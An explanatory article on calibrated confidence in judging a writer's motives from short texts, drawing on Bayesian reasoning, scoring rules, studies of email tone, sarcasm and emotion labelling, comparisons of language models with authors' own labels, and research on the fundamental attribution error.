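# How confident should AI be about people's motives when it has only a short text?

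## What does it mean to be calibrated about someone's motives?

Motive attribution is judging why someone wrote something, such as to hurt, deceive, manipulate or help. People have long made such judgements about each other's letters and notes, and they now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to make them. Often the only evidence is a sparse text, meaning a short message read with little or no knowledge of its author, history or setting. A judgement based on so little evidence can be wrong, and even when it is right, it can be more confident than the evidence justifies.

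A colleague who writes "Fine. Do what you want." may be angry and want the recipient to notice. He may be resigned, having made his case, lost, and decided that arguing further isn't worth the trouble. He may be typing in a hurry on his way into a meeting. Or he may mean it, because he has no strong view and is glad to let someone else decide. Any of these could plausibly lead him to write the same five words.

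*What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots interpret ambiguous social situations, defines a situation as structurally indeterminate when the behaviour supports several plausible interpretations, nobody can verify the person's intention at the time, and the interpretations lead to different understandings of the relationship or different next steps. The colleague's message meets all three conditions, the last because an apology would be appropriate if he was angry but would confuse him if he had just given his consent.

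### From the words to the person

"Why did he write that?" runs together several questions, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

Anyone who knows English can tell that the message literally gives the recipient permission to go ahead. The author's intention, meaning the effect he wanted the message to have, is harder to establish. He might have wanted to close the discussion, make the recipient feel guilty, or hand over the decision. To tell these apart, a reader needs at least the preceding exchange and some idea of how this colleague normally writes. If he ends every message with a full stop, the full stop after "Fine" carries no information.

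What the author felt is even harder to judge, because feelings and intentions don't always match. An irritated person may only want to end the conversation, and may choose his words to hide the irritation. The obvious evidence is his own report, which the reader of a short text doesn't have. *ChatGPT* (2023), an early evaluation of the chatbot, gives a small example. A human annotator had marked a short message as expressing gratitude, but the chatbot had called it neutral. The evaluators commented that ChatGPT could not recognise gratitude the speaker actually felt from so short a message without more information about the speaker. A human stranger would presumably have had the same trouble.

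Calling someone passive-aggressive or easy-going is a claim about how they behave on many occasions, and a message is evidence from only one. To support that claim, you would need to know how they act with different people and under different pressures. It's easy to draw such a conclusion too soon. A reporter who used ChatGPT as a couples' counsellor in 2025 wrote in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* that it "often decided too quickly that something was a pattern". She had mostly turned to it in moments of tension, so what she told it was a poor sample of the relationship.

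### Where models make these judgements

Some of this work happens out of the user's sight. Online platforms use models to moderate posts, and rules against harassment or incitement often depend on a post's purpose. Chatbots also have to assess their users' intent. Anthropic, which develops Claude, trains the model to recognise attempts to generate malicious code or create fraudulent content. It also works with a crisis-support organisation so that Claude doesn't misread a user's intent when the subject is self-harm. The text of a request may reveal very little about the user's motives. Anthropic described one misuse case in which an actor had Claude improve a tool for scraping websites and build systems to process posts from online communities that trade in stolen data. The company added that some of the techniques could also be used for legitimate purposes, so the full context matters.

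The more familiar case is a user who pastes in a message and asks what it means. The Associated Press (2026) reports that people who use AI for dating most commonly have a chatbot draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies. One man told the agency that fewer friends now text him for help decoding messages because they ask chatbots instead. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism and found autistic users who paste in confusing messages to look for subtext. One used the chatbot to tell reality from distortion when facing "subtle gaslighting". Someone in that position asks because their own reading feels unreliable, so the model's confidence is likely to influence them more.

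Figures on how common this is are less direct. In a May 2026 survey reported in Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of US adults counted as users of AI for emotional or social purposes. Of those users, 53%, or about one US adult in seven, agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Such advice may not involve interpreting a message, but it's hard to give without some view of the other person's intentions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled conversations sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships. The study counted only people asking what they should do, so "What did she mean by this?" on its own would probably have been excluded. One of its examples of what Claude should avoid is agreeing, based on one side's account, that a partner is "definitely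 gaslighting" the user.

### How much one message can show

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way of working out how sure a reader should be. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds before reading come from the base rate, which is how common the motive is among comparable messages. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is if its author has the motive than if the author doesn't.

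Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the messages colleagues send at this point in a disagreement are hostile, and that a hostile author is four times as likely as a non-hostile one to write "Fine. Do what you want." Before reading the message, the odds that it is hostile are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by four gives odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 23, or about 17%.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 messages come from hostile authors. If a fifth of those messages and a twentieth of the other 1,900 are worded identically, there are 115 identical messages, of which 20 are hostile. Hostile authors are four times as likely as the others to use that wording, but guessing that one of these messages is hostile would still be wrong about five times out of six.

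The answer depends heavily on the base rate. In an office where 30% of such messages are hostile, the same words bring the probability to about 63%. Starting from 5%, a reader would need a likelihood ratio of 171 to be 90% sure, and it's hard to think of five words, short of a threat or an open insult, that would have a ratio that high. Several pieces of evidence together can, because each multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, as long as that ratio accounts for what the reader already knows. If the colleague also left the next meeting without a word, and that is three times as likely from a hostile colleague as from a non-hostile one who sent the same message, the odds rise to 12 to 19 and the probability to 39%.

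Asking the same question again provides no new evidence about someone's motives (its likelihood ratio is one), so a model's confidence should not change. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented ambiguous social episodes to eight models over four turns, without adding any facts about the event. The final answers expressed more certainty than the first ones.

AI writing tools can also shrink a likelihood ratio towards one. An annoyed boss and a contented one who use the same tool may send much the same polite paragraph, which is then weak evidence of which of them sent it. Munis (2026), in *The rise of ‘social offloading’*, retells a training executive's story of an employee who suspected that AI had written her boss's message and then asked an AI tool to interpret it. If she was right, some of the tone she was asking about came from the software.

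In real cases, a reader has to estimate both the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate depends on whether the message is compared with everything colleagues send, everything this colleague sends, or only what he sends after losing an argument. Users also choose which messages to show a chatbot, and those are probably more hostile, on average, than the ones they don't show it, which is a reason to start from a higher base rate. But if a user chose a message because it sounded cold, the higher base rate already accounts for the coldness, and counting it again in the likelihood ratio uses the same evidence twice.

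### Scoring the confidence

Someone is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence are true. Calibration is measured over many judgements, so nobody can tell from the colleague's message alone whether 17% was well calibrated. But if a calibrated reader gives that figure for several hundred messages, about 17% of them should be hostile. The same test applies to a model's verbalised confidence, which is the probability or degree of certainty it states in its answer.

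Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of judgements that are right, and from the ability to rank cases, which means giving hostile messages higher probabilities than harmless ones. A reader can have any of these without the others. If 5% of messages are hostile, someone who says "5%" every time without reading them is perfectly calibrated. By treating every message as harmless, that person is also right 95% of the time, but finds none of the hostile ones. A reader who says "60%" for every hostile message and "40%" for every harmless one ranks them perfectly, and a cut-off at 50% classifies them all correctly. But this reader is poorly calibrated, because they should have said 100% and 0%.

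The Brier score measures the accuracy of stated probabilities. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

Suppose a model makes ten judgements of motive, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. Each right judgement adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the score, which is the average, is 0.33. If the model had stated 60% confidence in the same ten judgements, each right one would have added 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for a total of 2.40 and a better score of 0.24. A reader who knew nothing about the motives and answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is also better than the model's score at 90%.

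The arithmetic has a general form. If a judgement has a true chance p of being right and the reader states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term depends only on how uncertain the case is to this reader. The first term is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and it is zero only when q equals p. In the example it is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, which is why such rules are candidates for rewards in training.

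If the model in the example gives all ten cases the same confidence, its Brier score can't go below 0.24. To do better, it has to tell the easy cases from the hard ones. If it states 80% on five of the messages and gets four right, and states 40% on the other five and gets two right, it still gets six out of ten, but its score falls to 0.20. (A best guess can be as low as 40% when there are four or more motives to choose from.) The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and the ability to separate cases, and a poor score alone doesn't show which is at fault.

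Expected calibration error measures only the first. It groups judgements by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. The model that said 90% and got six of ten right has an error of 0.30. The measure is a poor guide on its own because the reader who says "5%" to everything has an error of zero.

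All of these calculations depend on knowing which judgements were right. That can be decided by an author label, which is what the writer reports having felt or meant, or by a reader label, which is what other people, or a model, take that to be. If the colleague meant his consent sincerely but everyone else in the office took the message for anger, a model's 80% estimate of anger looks overconfident against the author label and sensible against the reader label.

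## How well can readers tell what a writer felt or meant?

One way to test a reader's interpretation is to ask the writer what they felt or meant. Psychologists began doing this with students' emails in the early 2000s, and researchers have since used text messages, tweets and social media posts. Most of the readers in these tests are people, but the results are also relevant to language models, because a model given a pasted message has the same words as a human stranger and often nothing else.

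### Tone in email

Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, ran five experiments on how well people convey tone by email and how well they think they do. In the best-known one, students sent each other short statements on everyday topics, some sarcastic and some serious, by email or by voice. Senders expected their partners to identify the tone correctly nearly 80% of the time in both cases. Listeners were right about three-quarters of the time. Email readers were right 56% of the time, barely better than chance, but believed they had judged about 90% correctly. Someone who states 90% confidence and is right 56% of the time has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for always answering "50%".

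Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. A writer who means to be sarcastic hears the sarcasm in his head as he types, and finds it hard to imagine that a reader won't. To test this, they had senders read their statements aloud before predicting how readers would take them. Senders who had to read in the opposite tone from the one they intended, such as reading a sarcastic line seriously, were less overconfident. A high opinion of their own writing would not easily explain this result. In the last experiment, senders emailed jokes, and those who had first watched the jokes performed on video expected readers to find them funnier, although the readers received only the text.

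Egocentrism explains the senders' judgments better than the readers', because the readers did not know what tone was intended. But it also affects people who ask for help with a reply they have received. Their account of the exchange includes their own messages, which probably seemed clearer to them than to the other person.

Riordan and Trichtinger (2016) later found much the same overconfidence in three experiments, reported in *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*. Writers and readers of emails were both more confident than their accuracy warranted. Knowing the other person doesn't necessarily help, as Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness leads people to overestimate how well they communicate. Emoticons may help more. Thompson and Filik, whose research features in the Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Joking*, concluded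 that an emoticon can convey sarcastic intent more quickly than extra words can.

### What readers expect to find

When the wording leaves the tone unclear, readers can infer it from what they already believe about the writer. Epley and Kruger (2004), in *When what you type isn't what they read*, had students interview another student by telephone or by typed messages. Beforehand, each interviewer saw a photograph and questionnaire that supposedly belonged to the interviewee but were unrelated to the person answering. Some saw the profile of a smartly dressed Asian-American man who had high grades in physics and philosophy. Others saw that of a white man in a torn Metallica T-shirt who had low grades and a school football award.

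The experimenters typed out the telephone answers and sent them to the other interviewers, so both groups received identical words. After six questions, the profile no longer had a detectable effect on how intelligent the telephone interviewers thought their interviewee was, but it still affected the judgments of those who read the answers. A second experiment found the same pattern with racial stereotypes about shyness. The people who read the answers remembered them slightly better, so poor memory doesn't explain the difference.

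In a third experiment, the interviewers expected someone outgoing or someone shy. This time the expectation persisted in both voice and text, but more strongly in text. Two raters scored the ambiguity of each answer from 0 to 10; typed versions averaged 5.9 and recordings 3.9. Once the analysis took ambiguity into account, the difference between text and voice disappeared.

Some of this is consistent with Bayes' rule. If a message has a likelihood ratio near one, a reader should stay close to the odds they started with. The interviewers went wrong because their starting odds were based on made-up information, and the text contained too little to correct them. Someone who introduces a message to a chatbot with "my manipulative ex sent me this" may create the same problem.

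The finding is disputed, and each experiment had only about 20 to 30 interviewers per medium. Walther et al. (2010) objected to the experiments' assumptions about electronic communication and, using different methods, found that typed conversation corrected false expectations as well as speech did. People don't normally email transcripts of their telephone calls, but when Epley and Kruger repeated the third experiment with interviewees who typed their own answers, the results were almost the same. They also acknowledged that impressions formed by email tend to converge with those formed face to face as people exchange more messages, though this can't happen when a reader has only one message.

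### Everyday messages

Experimenters often choose statements whose tone is hard to convey. Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *I get u*, studied messages people had really sent. Participants found a friend's reply to an invitation, or an email from someone at work or school, and rated on a nine-point scale how positive or negative it had seemed to them. The sender then rated the tone they had intended. Senders' ratings averaged 7.39 and receivers' 7.25 for 171 texts, and 6.92 and 7.07 for 61 emails. Pollmann and Roos concluded that people correctly interpret the tone of everyday messages. Emoji, message length and the closeness of the friendship had no detectable effect on the gap between the two ratings of a text.

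This is good evidence against the common belief that people read messages as more negative than the sender meant, but weaker evidence that they read each message correctly, because readings that are too warm cancel out readings that are too cold in an average. The correlation between senders' and receivers' ratings was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. The published figures imply that the gap between the two ratings of a text had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

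The correlations may be low partly because most messages were friendly, which left little variation to detect. The sample probably also lost some difficult messages because participants had to invite the sender to take part. Receivers rated all 361 emails 6.62 on average, but rated the 61 whose senders responded 7.07. The emails people most want help interpreting may well be among the 300 whose senders didn't respond.

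Telling whether an emotion is positive or negative is also easier than identifying the exact emotion. Holtgraves (2022), in *Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages*, asked people to convey 22 emotions by text without naming them. Receivers knew the situation, such as being offered a dream job. When they had to name the emotion in their own words, they were right 20% of the time, though the scoring was strict and counted "mad" as wrong if the sender meant anger. When they chose from a list, they were right 46% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Of their wrong answers, 85% in the first experiment and 91% in the second still correctly identified the emotion as positive or negative.

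If the same holds for the colleague who wrote "Fine. Do what you want.", a reader might reliably notice that he isn't pleased but be unable to tell whether he is angry, hurt or just tired of the subject, which call for different replies.

Receivers had some idea of when they were right. In the version with a list, their confidence on an 11-point scale averaged 5.8 for correct answers and 5.4 for wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant but too small to help much in deciding which readings to trust. Senders' confidence was unrelated to whether the receiver had understood them.

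### Comparing models with authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared emotion labels from human and machine readers with the writers' own labels. They recruited 123 US social media users, who submitted 729 of their own posts from the past year. More than half of the posts included images as well as text. For each post, the users ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral".

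Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group of readers.

They scored the votes on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the emotions a reader names that the author also named. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the reader finds. A reader who ticks every box has perfect recall and poor precision, while one who ticks only the most obvious emotion may have the reverse. F1 combines the two so that a high score requires both:

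F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1. Each score below is an average over the listed emotions, so the F1 column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People dissimilar to the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

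The models did better because they found more of the emotions authors reported, but when they named an emotion, they were right no more often than similar readers. If authors reported an emotion in 100 posts, similar readers would, at the average rates, name it about 76 times and be right 29 times. The models would name it about 132 times and be right 50 times, so they would find 21 more real cases but also add about 34 false ones.

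If the models had just named extra emotions at random, their precision would have fallen, so they must have detected something that the human vote missed. But the models' vote labeled only one of 729 posts neutral (0.1%), while writers marked 6.3% of their own posts as neutral and human readers marked about 4%. A user who asks such a model what someone felt can expect it to name a feeling whether or not the writer reports having had one.

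The voting accounts for some of the gap. An emotion counted only if two of three human readers picked it, and people disagreed with each other more than the models did, so more of their labels dropped out. When similar readers were scored individually, their average recall was 0.39 and their precision was 0.32. So individual people also name emotions fairly freely, and are wrong about two-thirds of the time.

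The models answered only yes or no, so the study doesn't show how confident they were. But it suggests that, to be calibrated, they should have been roughly 40% confident, on average, in a label that matches the author's 38% of the time.

Confusion between near-synonyms such as joy and excitement explains only part of the error. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups, the models' F1 rose to 0.54 and the similar readers' to 0.47. Readers did well when a post contained "happy" or "thank you", but badly when a post used a smiley and introduced a pet dove, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism.

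Readers who were similar to the author did slightly better than dissimilar ones, with an average F1 of 0.30 compared with 0.28 when scored individually. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race made a statistically significant difference, but their median F1 stayed at 0.40.

Writers' labels for their own emotions aren't perfect either. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of them had no reasonable connection to the post, but kept them because nobody else can check what a writer felt. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), expert coders slightly preferred the emotion a language model proposed to the one the writer had disclosed, though the coders often disagreed with each other and both labels were usually plausible. Their preference shows that the model could describe the text convincingly, but doesn't guarantee that it had identified the writer's feeling.

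The gap between authors and readers also appears outside social media. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' reports of their emotions in customer service chats with outside readers' labels. Agreement was about 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.3 for how positive or negative the speakers felt and about 0 for how calm or agitated they were. The score for positive or negative feeling rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. People may show more of what they feel when they care about the subject.

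### Sarcasm the author meant

Sarcasm is closer to motive than emotion is, because it depends on what the writer was trying to do. For years, researchers built collections of sarcastic tweets by searching for hashtags such as #sarcasm or by asking readers to label tweets as sarcastic or not. The two methods often give different results. In one widely used collection, readers judged that 58% of the tweets with a sarcasm hashtag were not sarcastic.

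In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) relied on writers to label their own tweets. Twitter users each submitted one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets, explained why the first was sarcastic and rewrote it in plain terms. After quality checks, 4,484 tweets remained, 777 of them sarcastic. One user thanked a writer in a tweet for being so entertaining at a book signing. She explained that the writer had berated her there and accused her of lying about her travel plans, but the tweet gave readers little reason to suspect this.

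Three outsiders labelled each of the 459 tweets in the test set, and the majority label counted. They recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, but also saw sarcasm in 50 tweets whose authors meant none. Overall they were right about 83% of the time, only slightly better than the 81% they would have scored by calling every tweet sincere.

The likelihood ratios in the previous section were invented, but these counts give a real one. Outsiders saw sarcasm in 70% of the sarcastic tweets and 13% of the others, so they were about five times as likely to see it when the author was being sarcastic. In the test set, where 19% of the tweets were sarcastic, a tweet that an outsider judged sarcastic had a 55% chance of being so. If only 5% of messages were sarcastic, that chance would be about 22%. An outsider's impression of sarcasm is useful evidence, but in most settings a calibrated reader would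 need more before being confident.

The human readers had an F1 score of 0.62 at identifying sarcastic tweets. The best specialised program of the time scored 0.36. It found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but about three in four of the tweets it labelled sarcastic were not. Programs of this kind had scored as high as 0.87 on a collection built from hashtags.

Language models have become much better at recognising sarcasm since then, at least when it has a settled answer. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) tests models on posts about research, including a set of "hard sarcasm". Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all the hard cases and GPT-5 Mini 99%, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano recognised fewer than 5%. So a weak score may reflect the choice of model more than the difficulty of the text. But these posts aren't from iSarcasm, and success on them doesn't show that a model would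 have seen through the thank-you to the writer at the book signing.

### The limit on accuracy

Better reading prevents some errors, but not all, because people with different motives can write the same words. In the office example from the previous section, 20 of the 115 identical messages were hostile and the other 95 were harmless. A reader who sees only the text can do no better than to call them all harmless, which is right 83% of the time.

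The general rule is that for any text, the most accurate guess is the motive most common among the people who would write it in that situation. The highest accuracy anyone can reach is therefore

maximum accuracy = average over texts of the largest P(motive | text)

where P(motive | text) is the share of a text's authors who have that motive. If everyone who writes a given message has the same motive, the limit for that message is 100%. If they divide evenly among four motives, it is 25%, and a more intelligent reader can't raise it without further information.

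This limit does not apply to calibration. A reader who gives each of the 115 messages a 17% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, even though they can't tell which ones are hostile. Their Brier score is 0.14, the lowest possible for anyone judging those messages by their words alone.

It is unknown how well the best possible reader could identify writers' emotions from real messages. The models in Li and colleagues' study found emotions that people missed, and stronger models may find more, so human performance isn't the limit. Errors in the writers' own labels would lower even an ideal reader's measured score. Agreement between readers doesn't show that they are right. The five models agreed with each other more than the human readers did, but still matched the writers' labels only moderately well. If three chatbots give the same interpretation, it may be the most natural reading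 of the words, but not necessarily what the writer meant.

Information from outside the text does raise the limit. Pollmann and Roos describe a study by Sillars and Zorn (2021), in which people supplied emails they had received and found negative. On a seven-point scale of negativity, the recipients rated the emails 5.1 on average, while outsiders who read the same emails rated them 4.5. One email announced that all staff would have to work at least two Sundays a month. It offended its recipient, who went to church on Sundays. An outsider would need to know about the churchgoing to understand the offence, and would also need to know whether the manager was aware of it to judge whether he intended to offend.

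## Do people and models blame character when circumstances would explain the message?

The manager who announced the Sunday shifts may have been passing on a decision made by head office. If so, the email is weak evidence of his character, because almost anyone in his job would have sent it. A recipient who concludes that he is inconsiderate has given too much weight to his character and too little to his circumstances. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people read a short text and judged its author, so it is directly relevant to how people, and perhaps language models, interpret messages.

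### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students at Duke University to read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's true attitude. The students believed that another undergraduate had written it in a political science exam. Their booklets included the exam question, which told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to choose either side. The students then predicted how far the writer would agree with ten statements about Castro and Cuba, for a total score between 10 (strongly against Castro) and 70 (strongly in favour).

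| Who chose the side? | Essay defends Castro | Essay criticises Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Knowing that the essay was assigned only halved the difference between the two ratings. If the students had thought that an assigned essay revealed nothing about its author, the ratings in the bottom row would have been about the same.

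The students disagreed most about the assigned defence of Castro, whom few of them supported. Ratings of that essay's author had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 to 4 in the other three groups. Some students apparently went by what the essay argued, while others gave its content almost no weight because the position was assigned. The average rating of 44 may not, therefore, reflect how a typical student reasoned.

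Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed the instruction or hadn't believed it. In a second experiment, with 97 students, they presented the essay as a draft speech for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold. The students understood the constraint, and rated the freedom of a debater who had to defend Castro at about 2, where 7 meant complete freedom. But they still rated the writers of assigned defences as more pro-Castro, at 41.3 on average, than the writers of assigned criticisms, at 23.7. Having some students first write a speech for an assigned side themselves made no consistent difference.

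Other debaters in this experiment had apparently disregarded their instructions and written a balanced speech. Students rated those of them told to criticise Castro at about 40, almost the same as debaters who had defended him on instruction. A half-hearted criticism is a reasonable sign of sympathy, but Jones and Harris were surprised that students inferred about as much sympathy from an obedient defence. They took this as further evidence that students gave the instructions too little weight.

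Jones and Harris were cautious about why people attribute a speech's views to a speaker who didn't choose his side. A speech can reveal what its author knows as well as what he believes, and someone who argues well for Castro may have had practice. For a third experiment, they recorded speeches about racial segregation and gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still attributed the views in the speech to the speaker, whether or not he had chosen his side. Jones and Harris concluded that people do allow for circumstances, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

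### Explaining the finding

People tend to infer an attitude or trait that matches someone's behaviour, even when the situation constrained that behaviour. Researchers call this the correspondence bias, and many experiments have replicated it. Lee Ross introduced another term for it, the "fundamental attribution error", in 1977. He proposed that people have a mistaken theory of behaviour, in which character is a powerful cause and circumstances are a weak one. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) point out in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* that this is only one of many explanations for the experimental result.

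Gilbert and Malone, whose 1995 review Walker and colleagues summarise, proposed several reasons why observers wrongly blame character. The recipient of the Sunday email may not know that head office set the rota. He may know, but wrongly believe that most managers would have refused to enforce it. Or he may read a neutral sentence as a sneer. Other psychologists argue that people infer a trait automatically and then need effort to correct for the situation, so a busy or upset reader may never do so. More information would help with the first problem, but someone who misjudges how people behave under pressure can know who set the rota and still blame the manager.

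### Seeing hostility

People can blame someone's character without thinking that the person meant any harm. Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to interpret ambiguous behaviour as deliberately hostile, and the psychologist Kenneth Dodge and others have linked it to aggression. For example, a driver who takes being cut off as an attack may start tailgating the other car.

*Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most widely used tests of how readily people see hostile intent in what others do. Participants imagine themselves in 15 short scenes. Five involve a deliberate act, five an accident and five an act whose intention is unclear. In one scene, they walk past a group of teenagers and hear them laugh. Participants rate how angry they would feel, how much they would blame the other person and how intentional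 the act was. They also write down why they think the person did it and how they would respond, and trained raters score these answers for hostility and aggression.

The ambiguous scenes have no correct answer, so a high score shows that someone sees more hostility than other participants do, but not necessarily more than there is. People who are often mocked by strangers have good reason to think mockery is more likely when they hear laughter. Seeing malice in the accidental scenes is more clearly a mistake, because the description rules it out.

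Lyu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large, two models that are now old, to automate the slow work of scoring the written answers. They trained the models on answers from half of the participants, who were 85 people with traumatic brain injury and 85 without, and tested them on the rest. The models' scores agreed with the human raters' and reproduced the known differences between the two groups. But the models only had to recognise hostility in an explanation that someone had already written, such as "they were laughing at me". That is much easier than deciding whether the teenagers really were laughing at the person, and the results don't show how much hostility the models would infer from the laughter itself.

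### When a judgement of character is sound

Likelihood ratios help to separate a reasonable inference about character from an error. The ratio to use is the one that applies in the author's circumstances:

likelihood ratio = P(message | trait, circumstances) ÷ P(message | no trait, circumstances)

Suppose that a fifth of the people in a company are brusque by nature (the figures in this example are invented). On an ordinary day, brusque people send curt replies to 80% of emails and everyone else does so 20% of the time. A curt reply is four times as likely to come from any given brusque person as from anyone else, so it raises the probability that its author is brusque from 20% to 50%. The day before a deadline, those rates rise to 95% and 90%. A brusque person is then only about 6% more likely than anyone else to send a curt reply, so receiving one raises the probability only to 21%. A reader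 who knows about the deadline and still says 50% has made the fundamental attribution error.

The reader of a sparse text usually doesn't know whether the author faced a deadline. Suppose there is a deadline on half of all days, and brusque people face as many as anyone else. Brusque people then send curt replies 87.5% of the time overall, and other people 55%. A curt reply is about 1.6 times as likely from a brusque person, and the probability that its author is brusque is 28%. Answering "50%" would ignore circumstances the reader hasn't heard about. A calibrated reader has to average over the situations the author might have been in, including ones nobody mentioned.

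Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, applied the same reasoning to assigned essays. Two conditions must hold for such an essay to have a ratio of exactly one, and so provide no evidence of the writer's attitude. First, the person assigning the sides must have ignored the writers' attitudes, which isn't the case if a teacher lets the class's one Castro enthusiast write the defence. Second, the assignment must compel supporters and opponents equally, which it doesn't if a student refuses to write something he finds repugnant.

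Refusals do happen. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, cite a 1980 study by Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial school policy. They argue that psychologists have compared people with the wrong standard, one in which the situation fully determines what someone does. In their model, circumstances and character each make an action more or less likely:

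P(action) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + d))

Here s is the pressure from the situation and d is the person's own inclination. Both can be positive or negative, and when both are zero, the person acts half the time. For the Castro experiment, they assumed that about 70% of people opposed Castro and that an assignment exerted a pressure of s = 2, enough to make a neutral author (d = 0) comply 88% of the time. An ideal observer with these beliefs produced the same pattern of ratings as the students.

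A simplified version with only two kinds of author, supporters and opponents of Castro, shows why. Suppose 30% are supporters, who would choose to defend him 95% of the time, and the rest are opponents, who would do so 5% of the time. A freely chosen defence has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the probability that its author supports Castro from 30% to 89%. If the defence is assigned with s = 2, the formula implies that 99% of supporters and 28% of opponents would write it. The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.5, but the defence still raises the probability to 60%. An assigned criticism lowers it to 11%, compared with 2% for a freely chosen one. Assignment therefore shrinks the difference between the two essays from 87 percentage points to about 50, much as it did in the students' ratings.

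The result depends on how many opponents would comply, and 28% seems low for an exam, where a student who refused could lose marks. If all supporters and nine in ten opponents would write the essay, the ratio is only 1.1 and the probability should rise from 30% to about 32%. Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for their model because the original experimenters hadn't measured what the students believed. Walker and colleagues report that all reasonable choices give the same general pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show that the students' inferences were the right size.

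Morris and Larrick did measure such beliefs when they repeated the Castro study in 1995. Walker and colleagues report that Morris and Larrick asked participants questions such as how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write the essay if forced to. They also report that participants' judgements were consistent with their answers. Jennings reached a similar conclusion with a model that closely fitted the average judgements of 127 students.

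But people can reason consistently from false beliefs. Jennings also cites research in which participants judged essays that other participants had actually written on instruction. Their estimates of the writers' attitudes matched the essays better than they matched the attitudes the writers reported. Jennings therefore thinks that people's judgements are probably biased, but that the bias comes from their beliefs about situations and writers rather than from their reasoning. This seems the most plausible account of the dispute, and it means that good reasoning doesn't guarantee calibration. A reader who underestimates how often people do as they are told will be overconfident about character even if the rest of their reasoning is correct.

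People don't always favour character as an explanation, either. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, participants who already knew an author's opinion read an essay that matched it, and still inferred that the situation had influenced him. This is hard to explain if people generally overlook circumstances. Walker and colleagues can explain it with the same model, because someone who is unsure how strong either cause is should attribute the essay partly to both.

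Other critics reject the choice between character and circumstances. Sabini and colleagues argued in 2001 that situational pressure can often be redescribed as something the person wants. For example, a student who writes the assigned essay may want to please the person who assigned it. Bertram Malle argued in 1999 that observers rely mainly on what they think a person intended. Even "head office made him send it" implies a motive, such as wanting to keep his job. A recipient wondering whether the manager meant to offend learns more from that motive than from a judgment about whether character or circumstances mattered more.

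### Models as actors and observers

Jones and Nisbett proposed around 1970 that people explain their own behaviour differently from other people's, a pattern called the actor-observer asymmetry. For example, someone who fails a test may say that it was unfair, but say of a classmate who fails that she didn't study. The idea became standard in textbooks, but Malle found little sign of the asymmetry in a 2006 meta-analysis of the published studies.

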